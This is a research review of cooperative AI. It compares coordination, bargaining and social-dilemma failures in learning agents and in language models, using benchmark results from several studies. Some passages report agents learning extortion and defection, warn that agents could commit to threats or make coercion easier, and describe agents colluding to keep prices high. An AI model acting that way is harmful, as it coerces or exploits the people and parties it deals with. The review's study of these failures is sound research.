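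The tit-for-tat result isolates the role of fairness better. Agents with the same welfare function did almost as well as if they had trained together, while agents with different ones got nothing. This result nearly follows from the setup, since one agent learned to use A and the other to use B, but it does show that better training wouldn't help. Garrido-Merchán likewise argues that the choice between bargaining solutions depends on axioms rather than optimizers.

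When one agent expects A and its partner insists on B, the partner loses by doing so, so the running total of its gains never reaches the threshold for punishment. The two agents therefore mismatch forever. Punishment wouldn't have helped, because the harshest thing the first agent can do to the second is to keep using A, and the harshest thing the second can do to the first is to keep using B, which is what they were already doing.

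In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the agents made the opposite mistake. Taking a disagreement coin benefits the agent that takes it, so a partner with a different idea of fairness treated it as cheating and retaliated. One pairing of a utilitarian agent with an inequity-averse agent scored only 0.12.

When the two principles were swapped between the agents, however, the score was 0.92. The agent favoured by the cooperation coins was probably now willing to let its partner take extra coins, and the partner didn't insist on taking them. Different principles of fairness can be compatible when each agent's principle favours the other agent, even though they lead to conflict when each principle favours the agent that holds it.

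### Agents that accept several principles

Stastny and colleagues then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can switch between principles. Each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner appears to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as a difference in principles.

Suppose two agents in the format game both accept the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions but start with different ones. If both pick again at random after each clash, they have a 50% chance of matching each time, so they need two attempts on average, or ten if each set contains ten equally likely functions. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list should favour the functions its partner is most likely to use.

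In the format game, these agents failed to cooperate only when their sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, flexibility also helped the pairing that had scored 0.12. Its score rose to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent was flexible, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was flexible, whether or not its partner was too.

These agents are as easy to exploit as the ones described earlier that list the principles they accept, because a flexible agent keeps switching until it reaches whatever its partner insists on. The early draft contrasts this with a pure coordination problem in which agents announce which actions they would accept. There, accepting every action is never worse than insisting on one, because an agent loses nothing by following its partner.

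Stastny and colleagues give a short proof that the same trade-off applies to other algorithms. In the format game, suppose the second agent follows its part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 2. By the definition of an equilibrium, the first agent can't get more than 2 against that policy. Likewise, if the first agent follows its part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 1, the second can't get more than 1. If each agent sticks to its favourite equilibrium, they therefore get at most 2 and 1, which is worse for both than the 3 and 1.5 from a shared coin toss.

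To do better, at least one of them has to be ready to give way, which gives the other a reason to be stubborn. (Stastny and colleagues state this limit for any two such equilibria, but their argument only works when each agent follows the one it prefers.)

### How far the results reach

All of these experiments involve two agents in very small games, and each agent knows exactly what its partner wants. Real negotiators often have reason to hide what they want. The researchers also chose the welfare functions by hand, largely because standard training methods can maximize them easily. An agent can adapt only to the welfare functions on its list, so it can't deal with a partner that uses one its designers didn't anticipate.

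Some choices made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. Training with the utilitarian function in Bach or Stravinsky sometimes produced the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. They also tuned the training settings for good results in self-play.

LOLA's results in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game are weak evidence of normative disagreement. Nearly all the agents learned roughly equal outcomes, so the researchers labelled those with slightly less equal outcomes "utilitarian". Pairing agents from different groups caused little more failure than pairing agents from the same group.

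### Later research

Later research has not changed the main finding, partly because it has mostly tested other games. Cross-play tests have become more demanding. Kang and colleagues also pair agents with partners trained by different methods, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a score for such pairings taken from an earlier method, Any-Play. But in the games both papers study, all agents share the same reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a set of mixed-motive environments, notes that researchers have covered mixed-motive games less systematically than purely cooperative or competitive ones.

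Progress on shaping a partner's learning has centred on the prisoner's dilemma. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that agents can learn to cooperate without LOLA's explicit model of the partner. The agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against a wide variety of fixed strategies. They were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work out each partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

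This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner rewards their cooperation just enough to sustain it while taking most of the gains. But when two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents that trained without the fixed strategies, or that knew whom they were facing, learned to defect. Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where pressure from both sides leads to one obvious compromise.

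A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) comes closer to testing the distinction. Lee, Wang and colleagues used machine learning to discover DUOS, a learning rule that relies only on an agent's own experience. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents with the same training both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and pairs from different training runs behaved similarly.

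DUOS did much worse in Chicken. Lee and colleagues used the same payoffs as in the Chicken matrix above and gave DUOS the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma. Two rival methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, kept driving straight and DUOS didn't give way, so it mostly crashed against them. DUOS still came third, although it averaged 1.52 points per round across its opponents, below the 2 that each driver would average if both swerved at random half the time.

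These crashes are bargaining failures but not normative disagreements, because Chicken is symmetric and mutual swerving would have given each driver 3. Lee and colleagues suspect that SHAPER and M-FOS learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. The tournament left out Bach or Stravinsky and had no asymmetric bargaining problems, so it didn't test whether newer methods can overcome different ideas of fairness.

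Lee and colleagues left two of LOLA's successors, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, out of their tournament because their own implementations failed to reproduce the original results. This failure raises doubts about both methods, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents Advantage Alignment as suitable for complex settings with more than two agents.

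Demir and colleagues studied unequal agents in versions of the Coin Game and Harvest. In Harvest, ten agents gather apples, which stop growing back if the agents pick too many. In one version of Harvest, half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the others earned 1.5. Agents could also "zap" each other, which temporarily removed the target from the game.

Two existing methods reward agents for keeping their payoffs equal, and both backfired. Under one, the low earners stopped moving. Under the other, the low earners zapped the high earners because this narrowed the gap. When Demir and colleagues instead compared payoffs on each agent's own worst-to-best scale, described earlier, and made some related changes, the agents cooperated more and the targeted zapping disappeared.

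The first of those methods is closely related to the inequity-averse function that Stastny and colleagues used, so even developers who agree to value equality can build incompatible agents if they measure it differently. Demir and colleagues didn't test for this incompatibility, because they trained all their agents together.

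## How language models perform in each kind of situation

The agents in the last section learned each game from scratch. Language models start every game with tendencies learned in training, so we might expect a model that cooperates in social dilemmas to coordinate and bargain well too.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal article 2025), an early comparison, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-by-two games for ten rounds each. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and badly in games like Bach or Stravinsky. But the researchers scored each player only on its own points, so a model could do well in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting.

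When the other player defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. But if the researchers mentioned that this player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round.

GPT-4 played Bach or Stravinsky with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, so the two matched only every other round. When asked, it correctly predicted its partner's moves from the fifth round onward, but it didn't use the pattern in its own choices until Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before each choice. It then began to alternate in the sixth round.

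### The same models in different games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories using risks from a public database and the payoffs of six symmetric games. Each model advised both sides in a story separately, and it succeeded if its two answers led to the outcome with the highest total payoff. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the minister to accept limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised speeding up.

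The table leaves out the sixth game, a check in which one option is best for everyone. Nearly every model solved it. The second column gives the success rate of two players who choose at random. The last two columns come from variations discussed below.

| Game | Random choices | Average score | Change with a different partner (points) | Score with payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.47 | −12.8 | 0.03 |
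| Stag Hunt | 0.25 | 0.57 | −6.7 | 0.48 |
| Chicken | about 0.4 | 0.77 | −0.9 | 0.79 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.50 | 0.47 | +5.9 | 0.23 |
| Pure coordination | 0.50 | 0.80 | −7.5 | 0.97 |

The models averaged 0.47 in both the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, which is well above chance in the first game but slightly below it in the second. Only one of the four outcomes counts as a success in the prisoner's dilemma, so random choices would average 0.25. Either matching outcome counts in Bach or Stravinsky, so random choices would average 0.5.

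A model struggles to beat chance in Bach or Stravinsky when it plays both sides. If it chooses its side's favourite with probability q in either role, the two sides match with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/2. To do better, it needs a cue about which side should give way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68, so it must have found such cues in the stories, perhaps in the order of the options.

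In the Stag Hunt, both sides took the risky option in 57% of cases and both played safe in another 19%. So in many of the failures, the two sides matched, but on the worse equilibrium, because neither was confident enough to take the risk.

### Does one score predict another?

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, though it came only seventh in the Stag Hunt. Other models' rankings changed much more from game to game:

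| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Bach or Stravinsky | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

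GPT-4o came third in the prisoner's dilemma but second to last in pure coordination. Gemini 3 Pro came 13th in the prisoner's dilemma but tied for first in pure coordination. Gemini 3 Flash rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but tied for first in the Stag Hunt.

Cobben and colleagues don't report correlations between the games, but their scores for the 15 models imply these:

| | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Bach or Stravinsky | Pure coordination |
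|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| **Stag Hunt** | | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| **Chicken** | | | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | | | | 0.66 |

A model's performance in the prisoner's dilemma was almost unrelated to its performance in pure coordination. Models that did well in pure coordination also tended to do well in Bach or Stravinsky, which makes sense because both games require players to match their choices.

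Models' scores in the prisoner's dilemma, which has both greed and fear, are moderately correlated with their scores in the Stag Hunt (fear only) and in Chicken (greed only), but scores in the Stag Hunt and Chicken are hardly correlated with each other. This would be expected if how a model responds to greed is largely unrelated to how it responds to fear. By this measure, the Stag Hunt also looks more like a social dilemma than a coordination problem.

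This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only 15 models and several come from the same developer. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.5 to stand out from chance, and even the correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a moderate relationship.

A model can identify a game correctly and still score poorly in it. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game, Gemini 3 Flash did so correctly 97% of the time, yet it achieved mutual cooperation in only 18% of prisoner's dilemmas. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, identified only 11% of the games correctly but achieved mutual cooperation in 77% of prisoner's dilemmas. Success in the prisoner's dilemma seems to depend more on what a model tends to recommend than on whether it can analyse the situation.

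### Removing the story

That inclination to cooperate depends heavily on the story. When Cobben and colleagues showed 14 of the models only the payoffs, with options called "Action A" and "Action B", mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 0.98 to 0. The stories often involve harm to patients, workers or the public, which gives a model reasons to cooperate that aren't included in the two players' payoffs. This also helps explain why nearly every model defected in CoopEval, where the researchers told models to maximize their own points.

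The same change raised the average in pure coordination to 0.97. One likely reason is that "Action A" is an obvious focal point. Models already relied on such cues in the stories. In one, two hospitals have to choose between equally good data standards, Alpha and Beta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha because it came first in both the alphabet and the text.

This kind of reasoning works only if the other side sees the options in the same order. In a version of the stories with explicit payoffs, shuffling the order lowered coordination by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they may have relied more on the content of the stories.

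In Bach or Stravinsky, removing the story and leaving only the payoffs halved the average score. Most models then chose the option their own side preferred, whichever role they played, so their choices didn't match. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.68 to 0.11.

Llama 3.2 3B had the best score in this version, 0.94, apparently because it picked the same label every time. It scored 0 in the sixth game, where one option is better whatever the other side does. Matching alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can bargain.

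### Playing with a different model

In the main test, each model in effect played against a copy of itself. Because the models had no information about who was advising the other side, Cobben and colleagues could also pair one model's answer with another's.

Mixing different models lowered scores in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperative models played against models that defected. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 44 percentage points. Scores also fell in pure coordination, where two copies of the same model are more likely to choose the same focal point than two different models are.

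Pairing different models improved results in Bach or Stravinsky, and GPT-5.2's score rose by 22 points. Two copies of a model that chooses its own preferred option fail to match and get nothing, but that model can match with one that chooses its partner's preferred option. A developer who tests agents only against copies of themselves may therefore overestimate how well they coordinate and underestimate how well they bargain. The scores don't measure fairness, though, because a match counts as a success even if it always favors the same model.

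### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the outcomes by adding a few sentences to the stories. They tested six models with five remedies, including a message from the other side, a contract, and advice from a mediator.

In the contract version, the model reads that the other side has legally committed to the cooperative action. This should help in pure coordination, Bach or Stravinsky and the Stag Hunt, but a self-interested player would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma and go straight in Chicken.

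Across all the games, contracts raised the share of pairs that ended in an equilibrium by 10 percentage points, but raised the share that reached the best joint outcome by only 3. In Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, because each side read that the other had committed to swerving, so both often went straight. Messages announcing an intention to swerve raised the crash rate to 26%.

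These crashes are partly an artefact of the experiment's design, because the contracts existed only in the text and left both players free to go straight. A contract that bound both players would have made them swerve. The experiment still shows how a one-sided assurance that helps in a Stag Hunt can cause a crash in Chicken.

Mediation worked best, raising success by 31 points. But the mediator recommended each side's part in the best joint outcome, so the result mostly shows that models follow good advice. It doesn't show whether the two sides would accept the same mediator, or whether a mediator could find the best outcome without knowing the payoffs.

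Results are less clear-cut when models write their own messages. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used the FAIRGAME tool to run games between copies of GPT-4o and between copies of Llama 4 Maverick. The two agents could exchange one message before each choice. The games were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and the researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

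In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, messages helped the Llama agents keep cooperating, while GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages. In Bach or Stravinsky, the GPT-4o agents almost always chose different options at first. They gradually improved when they couldn't communicate, but improved much less with messages. Llama's coordination rose a little over the ten rounds without messages and fell slightly with them.

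One explanation is that an agent can use messages to insist on its favourite outcome, whereas without them it has to adapt to what the other agent does. In Vietnamese, however, messages made Llama do worse in the prisoner's dilemma and as well or better in Bach or Stravinsky, the reverse of the pattern in most of the English games. Given this difference between languages and the wide margins of error for Bach or Stravinsky, Buscemi and colleagues' findings don't support a general rule about which games messages help in.

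### No disagreement about fairness

None of these experiments tests normative disagreement. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, the sum of payoffs, the lowest payoff and a version of the Nash product all select the same outcomes in every game except Chicken. This is largely because the games are symmetric. In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, for instance, both matching outcomes score equally well under all three rules.

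Cobben and colleagues chose symmetric games to separate the strategic problem from differences in power or information between the players. This choice is reasonable for the prisoner's dilemma, and they expect their findings to carry over to unequal versions of the same dilemmas. Leaving out asymmetric games matters more for bargaining, where players often disagree about the differences between them. A model could do well in every game in the benchmark and still fail to agree with another model on whether to choose payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2.

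Even Chicken, the exception, doesn't really test this. The rules differ there mainly because outcomes often tie on total payoff. In a third of the stories, the total is the same whether one driver swerves or both do. GPT-5.1 made up the payoffs when it wrote the stories, and small changes to them can change which outcome counts as best. Such changes hardly affect the ranking of the models, but they do affect the average score of 0.77.

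### Cooperation and bargaining over repeated rounds

Affonso's study covers more kinds of game, including negotiation, and most of its games last ten rounds. Its 25 models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Coordination rates varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

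When models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of what was available, and Affonso reports that the more cooperative models did not demand less. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Only 16 models, most of them cheaper ones, played against each other, and none cooperated more than 57% of the time. The four Claude models that cooperated around 70% of the time played only against scripted opponents, so the data on demands between models doesn't cover them. Affonso also notes that Anthropic's models demanded 32–41% in the Nash demand game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Anthropic's models were also more cooperative on average, which suggests a connection between cooperating more and demanding less.

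Average demands are also a poor measure of success at bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two agents that each ask for 32% leave more than a third of the total unclaimed, while two that each ask for 51% get nothing. Demands within a narrow range can therefore lead to very different results, so judging a negotiator also requires knowing how often it reached a deal and what it received. Affonso leaves open whether the findings hold for negotiation in ordinary language, where agents can argue, make threats or explain what they need.

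The coordination rates have a similar problem, because they average games that need different skills. One is matching pennies, in which players who randomize correctly match half the time, so a pair that did so and matched in every round of the other five games would average only about 0.92. The rates also count both players hunting hare as coordination, even though they would do better hunting stag. Averaging these games together could make the models look more alike than they are. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, which give models no earlier rounds to learn from, scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.92 in pure coordination and from 0.23 to 0.68 in Bach or Stravinsky.

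The huge differences in cooperation are more convincing, but they also warrant some caution. Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent five times for the cheaper models, but only once for the nine frontier models. The two groups also faced different opponents, which matters because many models cooperate only if their partner does.

Comparing how models respond to the same behaviour avoids much of this problem. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, a difference far too large to be due to sampling error.

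### What has changed since GPT-4

GPT-4's refusal to forgive is still common among newer models. After a partner defected, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. The models Affonso tested differ more in the last round, when nobody can punish them for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round of ten but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Average cooperation rates, 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, give little indication of this difference.

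Models also still tend to choose their own preferred option in Bach or Stravinsky, at least when they see only the payoffs and play a single round. Pure coordination now looks much easier for them, but Akata and colleagues used different games and a different measure from the later studies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Newer models aren't consistently more cooperative than older ones. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Size may matter as well as age, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

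A company that updates its agent could therefore find that the new version coordinates just as well but treats its business partners very differently. These swings also make it risky to extrapolate to later models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both did very well at the coordination games described earlier, but neither Affonso nor Cobben and colleagues tested them.

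## Should research treat the three separately?

A model that cooperates reliably in social dilemmas may still bargain badly, so it makes sense to test agents in all three kinds of situation. It is a further step to make the three separate research priorities, each with its own methods and funding. The main advocates of doing so are researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and their collaborators, including Stastny and colleagues, who mostly want more work on bargaining. Their case rests on four premises:

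1. The three kinds of failure have different causes.
2. A remedy for one kind may not help with another, or may make it worse.
3. More capable agents should coordinate better, but may get into worse conflicts.
4. Researchers have neglected bargaining, because the dilemmas they studied had one obvious cooperative outcome.

Even if bargaining problems have different causes and remedies from coordination problems and social dilemmas, whether they deserve more effort also depends on whether progress in AI will solve them anyway and how much work people are already doing on them.

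### Do the failures have different causes?

If every agent always kept its word, the firms with a shared service could promise each other to pay for it, and both would pay. The firms with rival data formats would still disagree about which one to use. Their dispute would end if they stopped caring about the format, but that would not help maintain the shared service.

The best objection to treating the three separately is that they share many causes of failure. Hammond and colleagues list seven "risk factors", including private information, difficulty making commitments and competitive pressures that favour selfish agents, and describe them as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. Private information, for example, can cause failures between agents with the same goal as well as between rivals.

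Even the Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't sort causes by kind of game. Jesse Clifton's 2021 overview of its research lists five reasons why intelligent agents might end up in conflict:

- They are unsure how determined the other side is, or who would win a fight.
- They can't credibly commit to an agreement.
- They misread the other side's actions and punish a defection that never happened.
- They have made incompatible commitments.
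- They don't want an agreement, or even want to harm each other.

Incompatible commitments are a typical bargaining failure, but mistaken punishment is a problem of enforcement, which belongs with social dilemmas.

However, the same cause can have very different effects in different games. Dafoe and colleagues give an example in which two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while the second prefers C whatever the first does.

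| | Second works on C | Second works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **First works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **First works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

A research programme on private information would have to treat the three problems differently. If the first researcher doesn't know what the second prefers, C is the better choice only if the second is more than about 52% likely to choose it. The second can remove this uncertainty by saying "I prefer C", and has no reason to hide it. A house buyer, by contrast, gains by understating what the house is worth to them, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. The two firms with a shared service can know everything about each other and still not pay for it.

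### Do remedies carry over?

The table compares what four common remedies do in each kind of problem.

| Remedy | Pure coordination problem | Bargaining problem | Social dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Usually enough, if the agents share a language | Helps them find deals, but also lets them bluff and insist | Promises aren't credible without some other support |
| Enforcement of agreements | Unnecessary, since nobody gains by breaking a match | Makes more deals possible, but doesn't choose between them | Removes the temptation to cheat, if monitoring is good and cheap |
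| One-sided commitment | Helps, because the other agent follows | Wins better terms for one agent, but is disastrous if both do it | Invites exploitation, unless it depends on the other agent cooperating too |
| Shared standard of fairness | No help, because the options are equally fair | Can select an agreement, if both agents apply it in the same way | Settles what each should contribute, but not whether they will |

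The role of commitment differs most among the three. An agent can win a game of Chicken by committing to one action whatever the other agent does, but in the prisoner's dilemma such a commitment gives the other agent no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that committing to cooperate if and only if the other agent does can solve the dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, warns that the abilities that let an agent commit to a beneficial agreement could also let it commit to a threat. Work that helps agents escape social dilemmas could therefore also make them more dangerous in bargaining.

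Enforcement can have side effects too. In Fearon's model, states that care more about the future find agreements easier to enforce but hold out longer for better terms.

However, some remedies seem to work almost everywhere. Tewolde explains in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the theorem behind CoopEval's four mechanisms applies beyond social dilemmas. In any game where some outcome is strictly better for every player than one of the Nash equilibria, each mechanism can make that outcome stable. A platform designer might reasonably conclude that one good set of institutions is enough.

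The theorem doesn't solve bargaining problems, though. In the asymmetric format game, the firms get 4/3 and 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Both do better with 4 and 1 or with 2 and 2, so the theorem applies to both outcomes. A contract could make either one stable, but the firms would still have to agree on which contract to sign.

A better challenge is that some failures fit none of the three kinds. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested language models that could help others at no loss to themselves and were explicitly instructed to do so. The models had nothing to gain by cheating and no terms to dispute, yet some still failed to cooperate. Explicit protocols helped models that lacked competence, while incentives helped those that were able to cooperate but often didn't. This supports matching the remedy to the cause, but the useful distinction here was between ability and willingness rather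 than between kinds of game.

### Will more capable agents solve the problem?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less optimistic about agents with different goals, because an agent that pursues its own goal more effectively may do more damage to others. An AI assistant could, for example, reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. Few people would bother to do this by hand. More seriously, agents that are better at hacking or surveillance could make extortion easier.

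Greater capability could also reduce conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could search through more possible compromises, monitor agreements and act as mediators. The evidence from language models is mixed. Tewolde cites two 2025 studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less or became free-riders, but Affonso found no consistent trend across model generations. Yadav and colleagues found that capability didn't predict cooperation even when helping required no sacrifice, so more capable systems may not cooperate reliably even when their interests don't conflict.

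In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that better negotiators could still fail to solve bargaining problems, even if they see how much both sides would lose without a deal. He gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he says even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to resolve.

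One problem is that the two sides may judge agreements by different standards. Skill can help them find all the Pareto-optimal deals, but not decide which to choose. They could try to agree on a standard first, but each standard favours one side, so they would have to bargain over that too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". An agent could avoid the problem by accepting any offer, but others would then have no reason to offer it much.

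The other reason is that the two sides may start with different beliefs about each other. Suppose one side demands a concession worth 4 units and threatens an attack that would do its rival 10 units of harm. The rival should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If the threatening side expects the rival's estimate to be 60%, the threat looks worthwhile. But if the estimate is actually 30%, the rival will refuse, and the attack will follow if the threat was real. Both sides' estimates may be reasonable given what each has seen, and neither can just trust what the other says about its intentions.

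Torges considers the obvious reply that sufficiently reasonable agents would stop and work out together which principles are fair, or at least which ones both could accept. People often do this. Torges doesn't deny that AI systems might too, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such agents. Training may also fix an agent's standards before it meets its counterpart.

This argument shows that bargaining can fail between highly skilled agents, but not how often it would. Torges cites the ultimatum game as evidence that separate upbringings produce different standards. In this game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students are usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures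 than within one, but Torges considers this finding weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it just as well.

Clifton argues against leaving the problem to future AI systems, while accepting that people with trustworthy, highly capable AI assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation. Such assistants might not arrive in time, and competition could leave little time to consult them. Even if they did arrive, rival developers' assistants would have to bargain over how to design their successors. Clifton therefore wants people to understand bargaining well enough now to avoid building habits into AI systems that would make later agreements impossible.

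### Has bargaining been neglected?

Clifton wrote in 2021 that the sequential social dilemmas studied so far had "a single compelling 'cooperative' outcome". In real disputes, several outcomes might count as cooperative, and the parties disagree about which is best. A training method could therefore do well in the standard tests but fail to handle such disagreements, as Stastny and colleagues found with LOLA.

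This criticism applies to one part of AI research. Dafoe and colleagues' history of the field mentions work on automated negotiation from the 1990s and early 2000s, and economists have studied bargaining for much longer. But Dafoe and colleagues said cooperative AI would differ from existing multi-agent research by turning from zero-sum games towards social dilemmas. They did mention bargaining as one of several problems that alignment research tends to underrate.

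Bargaining has received more attention since 2021. A 2023 contest run with Melting Pot, a set of games for testing learning agents, covered coordination, bargaining, and enforcement and commitment, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants (2024). The foundation has since funded research on AI-assisted negotiation and a project at Uppsala University on how to measure AI systems' ability to coerce others. Work on safe Pareto improvements has also continued.

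The specific gap that Clifton identified remains largely open. Most of CoopEval's games are social dilemmas, Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, and Lee and colleagues' tournament left out Bach or Stravinsky. None of these studies was designed to test whether separately developed agents with different standards of fairness could reach an agreement. Normative disagreement still gets very little attention, although it is now too broad to say that bargaining as a whole is neglected.

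A neglected problem isn't necessarily important. Companies that sell negotiating agents already have a reason to make sure those agents close deals, so the market may solve much of the problem for ordinary purchases. Clifton's reply is that the Center on Long-Term Risk worries mainly about conflicts between extremely powerful AI systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic and might leave no chance to learn from it.

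That reply depends partly on values. The Center's main aim is to prevent suffering on a vast scale, and Clifton says avoiding catastrophic conflict is more clearly a priority for people who share this aim. He adds that others have reason to care too, because such conflicts could threaten humanity's survival or waste enormous resources. Someone concerned mainly with near-term commerce could accept the Center's claims about bargaining and still consider fraud or collusion more urgent.

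### How the field divides its work

The threefold division is one group's proposal, not common practice. The best-known overviews of cooperative AI divide the subject differently, as these four cases show:

| Case | Threefold division | Dafoe and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either format will do, but the agents choose different ones | Coordination problem | Common interest | Miscoordination |
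| Each firm insists on its own format | Bargaining problem | Mixed motives | Conflict |
| Neither firm pays for the shared service | Social dilemma | Mixed motives | Conflict |
| Two sellers' agents keep prices high together | No separate category | Mixed motives | Collusion |

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the agents' interests agree, and research topics by the skills that cooperation requires. Their citation count, which also sorts situations by how far interests agree, supports their view that researchers overlooked situations with room for cooperation. But the count puts bargaining problems and social dilemmas in a single mixed-motive category, so it can't show whether researchers neglected one in favour of the other.

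Hammond and colleagues also group the two together. They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that isn't Pareto-optimal, from a war to an overfished lake. Their report discusses bargaining in several places, including as a problem of private information and as a reason to study how agents choose between equilibria. One clear advantage of their division is that it includes cooperation that harms outsiders. Two sellers that keep prices high have escaped a social dilemma between themselves, but their customers pay more as a result.

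Funding doesn't follow the threefold division either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave the highest priority to understanding and evaluating what agents can do (their capabilities) and what they tend to do (their propensities). It said the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, so research on fully cooperative settings was less likely to score highly. This matches the Center on Long-Term Risk's view that pure coordination is less urgent, but doesn't favour bargaining over social dilemmas. Bargaining appeared within other categories. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists "valuing a certain fairness concept" as an example of a propensity, alongside vengefulness and spite. Another funding area covered tools to help people negotiate.

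The priorities changed again in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to interact, and oversight and control. The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, invites work on commitments, renegotiation and settling disputes between agents. It excludes AI mediation between people, as well as simple repeated games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. That condition would be hard to meet for most of the experiments that support the threefold division.

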